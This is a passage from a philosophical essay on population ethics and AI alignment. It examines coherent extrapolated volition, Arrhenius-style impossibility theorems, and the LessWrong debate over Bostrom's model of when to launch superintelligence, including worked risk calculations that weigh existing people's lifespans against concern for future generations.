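Yudkowsky would weigh a wish by how many people share it, how strongly they hold it and whether it is "muddled", his word for wishes that contradict themselves. A weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent of humanity might be outweighed by a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. The system would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A horrified minority might therefore be enough to stop Misery, which would help the hundred in it. But a minority who shared Benatar's belief that birth is a harm might stop Large in the same way.

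When nobody can predict what people would come to want, Yudkowsky's system would wait and keep options open. This favours humanity's survival, because extinction would rule out every other option. It is less clear what waiting means in Choice 1. If the system waits a century for people to decide, the hundred who could have lived this year never will, though other people may live later. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wants the system to shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing.

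Yudkowsky treated these rules as tentative even when he published them. Later in the same essay, he worries that a system built on compromise could never get rid of compromise, and suggests that a strong enough agreement might need the power to rewrite the starting rules entirely. His later post *What I Think, If Not Why* describes the idea as overlaying the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species and keeping whatever has the most coherent support. A person reaches reflective equilibrium when their principles and their judgements about particular cases fit together. People could reach different equilibria, so whether a minority could block Misery or Large depends on details that Yudkowsky left open.

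### A question on LessWrong

In February 2026, users of the online forum LessWrong argued about whether coherent extrapolated volition amounts to a person-affecting ethics. They were discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which considers only the interests of existing people when examining when to launch superintelligence. One commenter asked whether the proposal wasn't "pretty much" a person-affecting view put into practice, since it leaves out the dead, future people, animals and aliens, except to the extent that the people it consults care about them.

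A critic of the paper, apparently Oliver Habryka judging by how others in the thread address him, replied that the term practically always refers to views on which welfare is what matters. He added that the paper takes an even narrower perspective, which counts only the experiences of people alive now and not their preferences.

The questioner is right that Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition gives the unborn no direct say, but leaving them out of the consultation doesn't determine how outcomes are ranked. Habryka sees that following preferences differs from holding a person-affecting view, but he wrongly treats such views as necessarily about experiences. A desire theorist can hold one too. Another participant told him that most people who say they have a person-affecting view care a good deal about preferences. If such a view gives weight to people's life goals, Habryka's strong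 wish for humanity to survive would count in favour of its survival. Habryka replied that he had meant only the welfare-utilitarian kind. But a view that gives weight to life goals would still count humanity's survival because it was good for Habryka, while coherent extrapolated volition would count it because he wanted it, whether or not it was good for him.

Another participant argued that the two nearly coincide in practice, since most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Habryka accepted that they would coincide if people were indifferent to everyone not yet alive, which he thought exceedingly unlikely. His opponent doubted that anyone could know what people would value after reflection, but that doubt applies to both their claims, since no survey has measured idealised preferences.

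Habryka would accept something close to the present-preference rule without holding a person-affecting ethics. He rejects objective moral facts and thinks that, for him, morality comes down to his own extrapolated preferences. He supports satisfying the preferences of everyone alive because he expects that kind of cooperation to make the future go best by his own values.

### Wanting whatever is right

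Ines could also tell her system to do whatever is morally right about the number of people, and admit that she doesn't know what that is. Gabriel gives a similar request, "do what is best for everyone", as an example of an intention that refers to values. Carrying out such a request requires more than knowing what is in the speaker's mind.

Suppose Ines believes in presentism. If she wants the system to act on her belief, it should pick Small in Choice 1. If she wants it to do what is right even where she is mistaken, it should pick the option that the correct view favours, which is Small under presentism and Large under the total view. If everyone alive had this second wish and put it above all others, the present-preference rule would give the same verdicts as the correct population ethics, however it combined their wishes. But most people would probably give up only so much to do what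 is right. Someone who would give up at most half a point would still choose Small, because choosing Large means giving up a whole point.

Even a system with such a devoted principal has to find out what is right. Gabriel notes that in practice we can align AI only with beliefs about value, not with value itself. Suppose the system concludes that presentism has a 99 per cent chance of being correct and the total view has a 1 per cent chance. If it acts on the more likely view, it picks Small. If it instead multiplies each view's figures by the chance that the view is correct and adds the results, it picks Large, which gets 0.99 × 27 + 0.01 × 827 = 35, while Small gets 30.

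These figures are the same as those from giving the hundred a combined weight of 0.01, because the system's confidence in the total view takes the place of people's concern in the calculation. Any confidence above 0.375 per cent favours Large. The calculation assumes that a point of welfare is worth the same on both views, which neither view implies. A principal who leaves everything to morality therefore still needs some method for acting when morality is uncertain.

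There may also be no correct answer, in which case the system needs a fallback, such as what Ines herself would conclude after long reflection. Yudkowsky would start with that kind of reflection. He expects his system to discover any moral argument that would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, so it needs no separate instruction to do what is right. He doubts that such an argument exists. A moral realist, who thinks there are moral truths independent of what anyone believes, might worry instead that the correct population ethics could be one that many people would never accept, however long they thought about it.

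### What every ranking has to give up

Reflection on population has a special difficulty, because some of the judgements people find most obvious contradict each other. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's proofs of this to the goals of AI systems. The simplest proof uses four conditions, roughly as follows.

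- **Quality:** some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.
- **Inequality aversion:** if a few people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above that of the badly off.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally happy and happier than anyone in the other, that one is better.
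- **Dominance addition:** making everyone who already exists happier, and adding people with lives worth living, does not make things worse.

The next table shows how they conflict. It assumes that 1,000 people at level 100 are happy enough to satisfy the quality condition, that a life at level 3 is barely worth living, and that a million people count as "enough others". The last column covers only the 1,000 people alive now.

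| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare | Welfare of the thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Q: the thousand at 101, a million more at 1 | 1,101,000 | 1.1 | 101,000 |
| R: all 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| S: all 1,001,000 at 3 | 3,003,000 | 3 | 3,000 |

Dominance addition implies that Q is no worse than P, inequality aversion implies that R is at least as good as Q, and egalitarian dominance implies that S is better than R. It follows that S is better than P. But the quality condition implies that P is at least as good as S, so no consistent ranking can satisfy all four conditions.

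Suppose that after long reflection Ines ranks populations by total welfare, Omar by average welfare and Lena by the welfare of people alive now. Each ranking is consistent but violates a different condition. Ines rejects quality, since she puts S above P. Omar rejects dominance addition, since the million newcomers lower the average. Lena rejects inequality aversion, since the thousand would lose nearly everything in R. If the three vote on each pair, Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats S by 2 to 1, and S beats R unanimously. The majority ranking satisfies all four conditions but is cyclic, even though no voter's ranking is. A narrow view that adds up gains and losses to people who exist in both outcomes produces the same cycle.

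Eckersley argues that training a system on human judgements does not remove the problem, because the people supervising it will show the same conflicts when they choose between pairs of outcomes. He also worries, in a footnote, that pooling the preferences of existing agents may already commit us to more person-affecting views, and could lead to a "dictatorship of the present", in which the far future cannot affect the ranking. That depends on what the existing agents want. If they include Ines, who ranks outcomes by total welfare, the far future can affect the result a great deal.

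Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of the disputed conclusions into an AI system while people disagree so much, and would rather it treat some comparisons as uncertain. He proves that at least two of the four comparisons must be left open. If the system doubts only whether P is at least as good as S, the other three judgements still imply that S is better. He lists things a system could do when it cannot tell which option is better, such as do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and calls none of them ideal. Doing nothing is an especially odd answer here, because it also determines who will live.

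### Whether reflection removes the contingency

Under the plain present-preference rule, whether a hundred good lives exist can depend on what three people happen to want. Idealising their wishes removes part of this dependence. Omar's mistake about the hundred would no longer affect whether they exist, and propaganda that works by spreading falsehoods would lose its effect. Yudkowsky also hopes to anticipate moral progress. He points out that within living memory black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and expects that later generations will find some of our ordinary practices just as appalling. A system that predicted this could act on the better judgement now.

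If everyone's idealised preferences would be the same, it would not matter much whom the system consulted. You would gain nothing by killing people who disagreed with you, because the survivors would still reach the same conclusion. Leaving out the unborn would not harm them either, as long as they would have reached that conclusion too.

The case against starts from how much people differ. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game behaves on a very large board. Nobody has shown that more knowledge would lead two such people to the same view about how many humans should exist. Other critics fear that the order in which people hear arguments would determine which ones persuade them. Lena might end up with a weight of 0.002 if she heard the case for the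 total view before the case for presentism, but a weight of zero if she heard them in the opposite order. As the only principal, she would choose Large in the first case and Small in the second. One reply is that people who learned about this effect would dislike it and keep reflecting until the order made no difference. Perhaps they would, but there could still be more than one stable view for them to reach.

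The result also depends on the method. Someone has to decide how far to extrapolate, what counts as being a better person and how to treat people who remain opposed. Yudkowsky would let the system revise these decisions by asking what humanity would prefer, but he admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones. This could give a utilitarian reason to reject the whole idea. *CEV*, a post that criticises the proposal, argues that a future governed by humanity's extrapolated values might contain far more suffering than one in which an AI system had turned everything into paperclips.

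A defender can answer that philosophers also have nothing better than reflection. Parfit argued for his principles by testing them against his readers' judgements about Clare, Mary and Tom, and other readers might have judged differently. But he treated those judgements as evidence about which outcomes are better, and evidence can mislead. If a whole species reflected carefully and decided it wanted Misery, Parfit could say that the species was wrong. Yudkowsky would take whatever answer he would give after enough knowledge and growth and "call it the right answer". On that account, what people would want after such reflection cannot differ from what is right, so the hundred depend on the people reflecting coming to care about them.

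The little evidence on the effects of reflection comes from the surveys, in which participants told to think carefully moved closer to total welfare, at least for happy populations. Yudkowsky had in mind much more than a few minutes' thought. Arrhenius's theorem also gives some reason to expect disagreement to last, since better information about the world would not settle which of the four conditions Ines, Omar and Lena should give up. If they never agree, killing one of them changes the result again. Without Lena, Ines and Omar split evenly on P against Q and on P against S, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule would choose the population.

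## A worked case: when to launch superintelligence

People may have to decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, long before they agree about which populations are best. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch it if only the interests of existing people count. He calls this a person-affecting perspective, though in practice it is presentism, and contrasts it with an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might ever live.

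Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will probably be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might improve it. But a launch that goes wrong could kill everyone at once.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. He assumes that if a launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average.

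Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching now rather than never raises life expectancy if:

(1 - x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds when x is below about 97 per cent. The general formula uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, m0 and m1, and the quality of a year of life before and after, q0 and q1:

x < 1 - (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

With a constant death rate, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate, so m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 per cent. If the new medicine adds only 20 years and life is no better, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

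The 97 per cent limit also depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He also considers people who discount future years by 3 per cent a year. To them, the shorter life is now worth about 18 years and the longer one about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent. This calculation still counts only people's own lives. Bostrom's confidence in the general conclusion varies slightly between copies of the paper. On his website he calls it "clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, and in the *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* post on LessWrong he calls it "plausible".

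### Waiting for a safer launch

People could also wait while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, and research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth each year, but about 2.5 per cent of the living die each year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, existing people then live longest on average if the launch comes after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is only eight months.

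Both waits end at the same level of risk. Bostrom's solution implies that people should launch once x has fallen to:

(m0 - m1) / (m0 + r)

Here r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, about 0.105 in this example. The acceptable risk is higher for people who are likely to die soon. A grandmother with five years left would do best with a launch today, at a risk of 50 per cent. Her grandson, with seventy years left, would do best with a launch in 14 years, when the risk would be about 11 per cent.

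Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have the finished system to study.

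### Concern for relatives and for future people

Bostrom expects concern for relatives to be "roughly a wash", because the grandmother might want to delay the launch for her grandson's sake while he might want to hurry it for hers. If each cares about the other's life half as much as their own, each life counts one and a half times in the sum of utilities. Every total then grows by the same proportion, so the best date stays the same. These effects would not cancel out if some people had more relatives and friends who cared about them than others did, but Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect this to favour either the young or the old.

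Mutual concern among the living changes how much weight each of them gets, whereas concern for people who do not exist yet adds lives that the sum had left out. Bostrom mentions such concern in footnote 14, where he explains why people's stated preferences about timing may not match their interests. They may have mistaken beliefs or want glory or profit, and they "may also have non-person-affecting preferences, such as over possible future generations". His models give no weight to those non-person-affecting preferences, but someone applying the present-preference rule has to count them.

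### Putting a number on the wish

Suppose each living person wants humanity to continue as much as they want V extra years of their own life. The values of V below are illustrations, since neither surveys nor birth rates have measured it. Suppose also that humanity will certainly continue if nobody launches superintelligence, and that it will continue after a successful launch. People then get 40 + V without a launch, 1,400 + V if a launch succeeds and nothing if it fails. They prefer to launch if:

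(1 - x) × (1,400 + V) > 40 + V

We can rearrange this as x < 1,360 / (1,400 + V), so the more they care about humanity's continuation, the less risk they should accept.

But some people may want a future that humanity can reach only with superintelligence, such as one in which trillions of people live around other stars. Without a launch, they get only their own 40 years. They prefer to launch if x is below 1 - 40 / (1,400 + V). The more they care about that future, the larger V is and the more risk they will accept. The table compares the two limits.

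| V, in years of one's own life | Highest acceptable risk if the future is secure without AI | Highest acceptable risk if the future requires AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 40 | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| 1,320 | 50% | 98.5% |
| 12,200 | 10% | 99.7% |

Someone with a V of 40 would be indifferent between dying today so that humanity could continue and living another 40 years as part of the last generation. This strong commitment lowers the limit by less than three percentage points, because the chance of 1,400 more years outweighs nearly everything else. The effect is much larger for people who discount later years by 3 per cent. If they value humanity's continuation as much as all their remaining life without AI, the limit falls from 44 to 28 per cent.

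Most people would probably be unsure whether the future they want requires AI. Let s be the chance of getting that future without it, so that not launching is worth 40 + sV. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if s is above 1/35, or about 3 per cent, and raises it if s is below that. If V is 1,320 and s is one half, the highest acceptable risk is 74 per cent. As V becomes very large, people's own lifespans stop mattering to the choice, and they pick whichever option gives humanity the better chance of that future.

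### Why a vast future may still be worth waiting for

Wanting a future that requires AI is a reason to launch superintelligence if the only alternative is never launching it, but it may not be a reason to launch soon. If people are certain to launch eventually and nothing else threatens humanity, they can still reach that future after a delay, and they are more likely to reach it if the delay makes the launch safer.

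In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, adding a V of 1,320 moves the best launch date from 9.4 to about 16.7 years away and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 9 per cent. This is true whether or not the future requires AI, because under these assumptions people lose that future only if the launch fails.

Wanting that future is a reason to launch earlier only if people might lose their chance of it by waiting. A war could destroy civilisation first, or, as Bostrom warns, a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. In this example, the wish would favour an earlier launch than self-interest does only if the chance shrank by more than about 2.4 per cent a year, a rate that would halve it in 29 years.

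A LessWrong commenter tested Bostrom's results another way, by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same example, they could then wait about ten years longer, which would cut the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent. Living people can therefore make the future much safer by giving up fairly little, but a presentist has no reason to give up even that much unless doing so also benefits someone alive.

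### What Kulveit thought the model left out

The discussion under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* began with an objection that a later comment attributes to Jan Kulveit. He complained that the paper combines a person-affecting stance with an "impoverished" form of utilitarianism that leaves out much of what ordinary people want, which may include having happy children, keeping the world from ending, or living in a world they understand. He also thought the paper's surgery comparison gave the patient's wishes no role, as if a utilitarian planner were to decide when to operate.

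Bostrom answered that the person-affecting stance may be one part of a more plausible view, and so is worth studying separately, though he doesn't regard it as the whole truth. He replied that working out the risks of the surgery can help patients decide without taking the decision away from them. On children, he pointed to his discussion of relatives, where people's concern for their parents favors the opposite choice.

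He suggested that AI might help people understand the world, which most of them already understand poorly. This is a reasonable answer to people who want better explanations, but less so to people who want life to stay familiar. If people value a familiar world as much as 660 extra years of life, and even a successful launch would take it from them, the limit in the simplest model falls from 97 to 50 per cent, although nobody in this version cares about future generations.

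Bostrom's answer about the world ending is less convincing. He said this preference belongs in an analysis of how to minimise extinction risk, which he had left for possible future work. But he describes that analysis as impersonal, so it would count future people's welfare whether or not anyone alive cared about them, and it would give Kulveit's wish no weight of its own. To count the wish itself, we need a third calculation, such as the one with V.

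### Whether the two positions coincide in practice

Habryka, who distinguished the paper's perspective from one based on living people's preferences, also objected that Bostrom had not made his central assumption clear enough. Bostrom asked whether it could be clearer than in the title, which ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka replied, correctly, that considerations for existing people are not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about the future of humanity.

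The participant who thought the two approaches nearly coincide in practice argued that concern for humanity would have to be very strong to outweigh people's interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. How strong depends on how people value a very long life. Suppose the launch carries a 20 per cent risk and humanity is secure without it. In the simplest model, people prefer never to launch only if V, the value they place on humanity's continuation, is above 5,400, or 135 times the value of their remaining 40 years. If they discount later years by 3 per cent, V needs to be only a little more than twice the value of their remaining lives.

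The claim that the two coincide is therefore fairly plausible for people who would give up almost anything for another thousand years, but much less plausible for people who care mainly about the next few decades. It is also more plausible when the question is whether to launch than when to launch. In the example where waiting makes the launch safer, a V of 1,320 delays the launch by about seven years, but someone with the same V would still accept a 50 per cent risk if the only alternative to launching now were never launching.

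Bostrom and Habryka also disagreed about how governments behave. Bostrom thought that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live, and noted that they often leave later generations with large debts. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people than about present ones, but he thought nearly any elected politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

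Both could be right, because a government may give future people far less weight than total utilitarians do and still give humanity's survival enough weight to reject a 20 per cent risk. Bostrom shows that presentism describes governments better than the opposite extreme, total utilitarianism, but that does not make it an accurate description.

### An earlier generation's gamble

Habryka also thought that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

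Suppose that people in the year 1800, with an average of 40 years left to live, had found a drug that everyone would have to take together. It had a 4 per cent chance of giving them all 1,400 more years and a 96 per cent chance of killing them all. Taking it would have raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56, so a presentist who added up years of life would have recommended it. But if they had valued humanity's continuation as much as 17 extra years of life, they would have preferred not to take it.

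A presentist could reply that this is hindsight. Because we exist, we are glad that people in 1800 did not take the drug, but nobody would have missed us if we had never been born. The example does show why the surgery comparison can mislead. Many patients care more about their grandchildren living on than about their own last years. The grandchildren survive a failed operation, but a failed launch in Bostrom's model kills them too and leaves no later generations.

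Bostrom defended his method by saying that philosophers often work out what follows from a position they don't fully accept, as he had done with the impersonal perspective in earlier papers. Habryka did not object to that, but he complained that the paper sometimes leaves out the qualification that it is arguing from one perspective, as when Bostrom calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence. Bostrom had stated that limit a few sentences earlier, and he adds that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. But even if the analogy suits someone with a V of zero, people with a V of 12,200 should reject a launch with an 11 per cent risk if humanity is secure without AI.

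### A certain death for most or a chance of death for all

In the simplest model, x is the chance that everyone dies. In footnote 21 of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that x could more generally be the share of the population expected to die at launch. Another LessWrong commenter used this footnote to compare two launches. The first is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gives the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, just above the 40 that people have without a launch. The second has a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years, so the expected average is also 42. The model therefore ranks the two launches equally, and slightly above not launching.

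The commenter argued that most people would find the certain killing horrifying, but that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it could end humanity, while the 3 per cent who survive the killing could still have descendants.

The calculation with V supports the second part of this argument. If humanity is secure without a launch and the survivors could carry it on, the certain killing is worth 42 + V, not launching is worth 40 + V, and the gamble is worth only 42 + 0.03V. Once V, the value of the wish in extra years of life, is above about 2.1, people reject the gamble but still prefer the certain killing to not launching. Presentists who add up life-years treat the gamble and the certain killing as equal.

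But if people with that wish cared only about humanity's continuation and average lifespan, they would still prefer the certain killing to no launch at all. To reject the killing, they would also have to object to sacrificing most people to benefit a few.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy on the model's assumptions. He added that choosing people at random and killing them may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also care about unequal outcomes, and killing people at random would be certain to leave a few with enormously long lives and everyone else dead. These are good reasons to treat the two options differently, but none of them depends on the loss of future generations, which the commenter thought made the gamble worse.

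### Asking people for their consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom raises many of the same objections as Kulveit. He cares about future generations, and he points out that when Bostrom discusses concern for others, he considers only people alive now. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept a risk anywhere near 95 per cent in return for living to a thousand, and thinks most would find even 1 per cent absurd. He cites no survey, so this is a guess.

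He considers the reply that people are confused about what they want, and that a better understanding would bring their preferences closer to Bostrom's model. He calls this paternalism and rejects it when pursuing a longer life means accepting a large chance that everyone dies. The reply would also be hard to defend on the present-preference rule. Better information might change how much people want to live to a thousand, but it need not change their concern for future people, just as it did not change Lena's vote in Choice 1.

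Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's consent, because a single objector could then block the launch forever. His standard differs from both the life-expectancy calculation and a sum of preferences. A majority could refuse a launch that would lengthen the average life, because they distrusted the developers or wanted humanity to be safe. A majority could also consent to a launch that a sum of preferences would rule out, if a minority had a very high V.

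A vote would leave out not only future people but also the youngest people alive, whom a presentist counts. In the example where the risk falls by a tenth each year, the grandmother can vote to launch today. A newborn with seventy years left would do better if the launch waited 14 years but has no opinion about superintelligence, so a rule that follows only people's own wishes gives the baby no weight unless someone else represents it.
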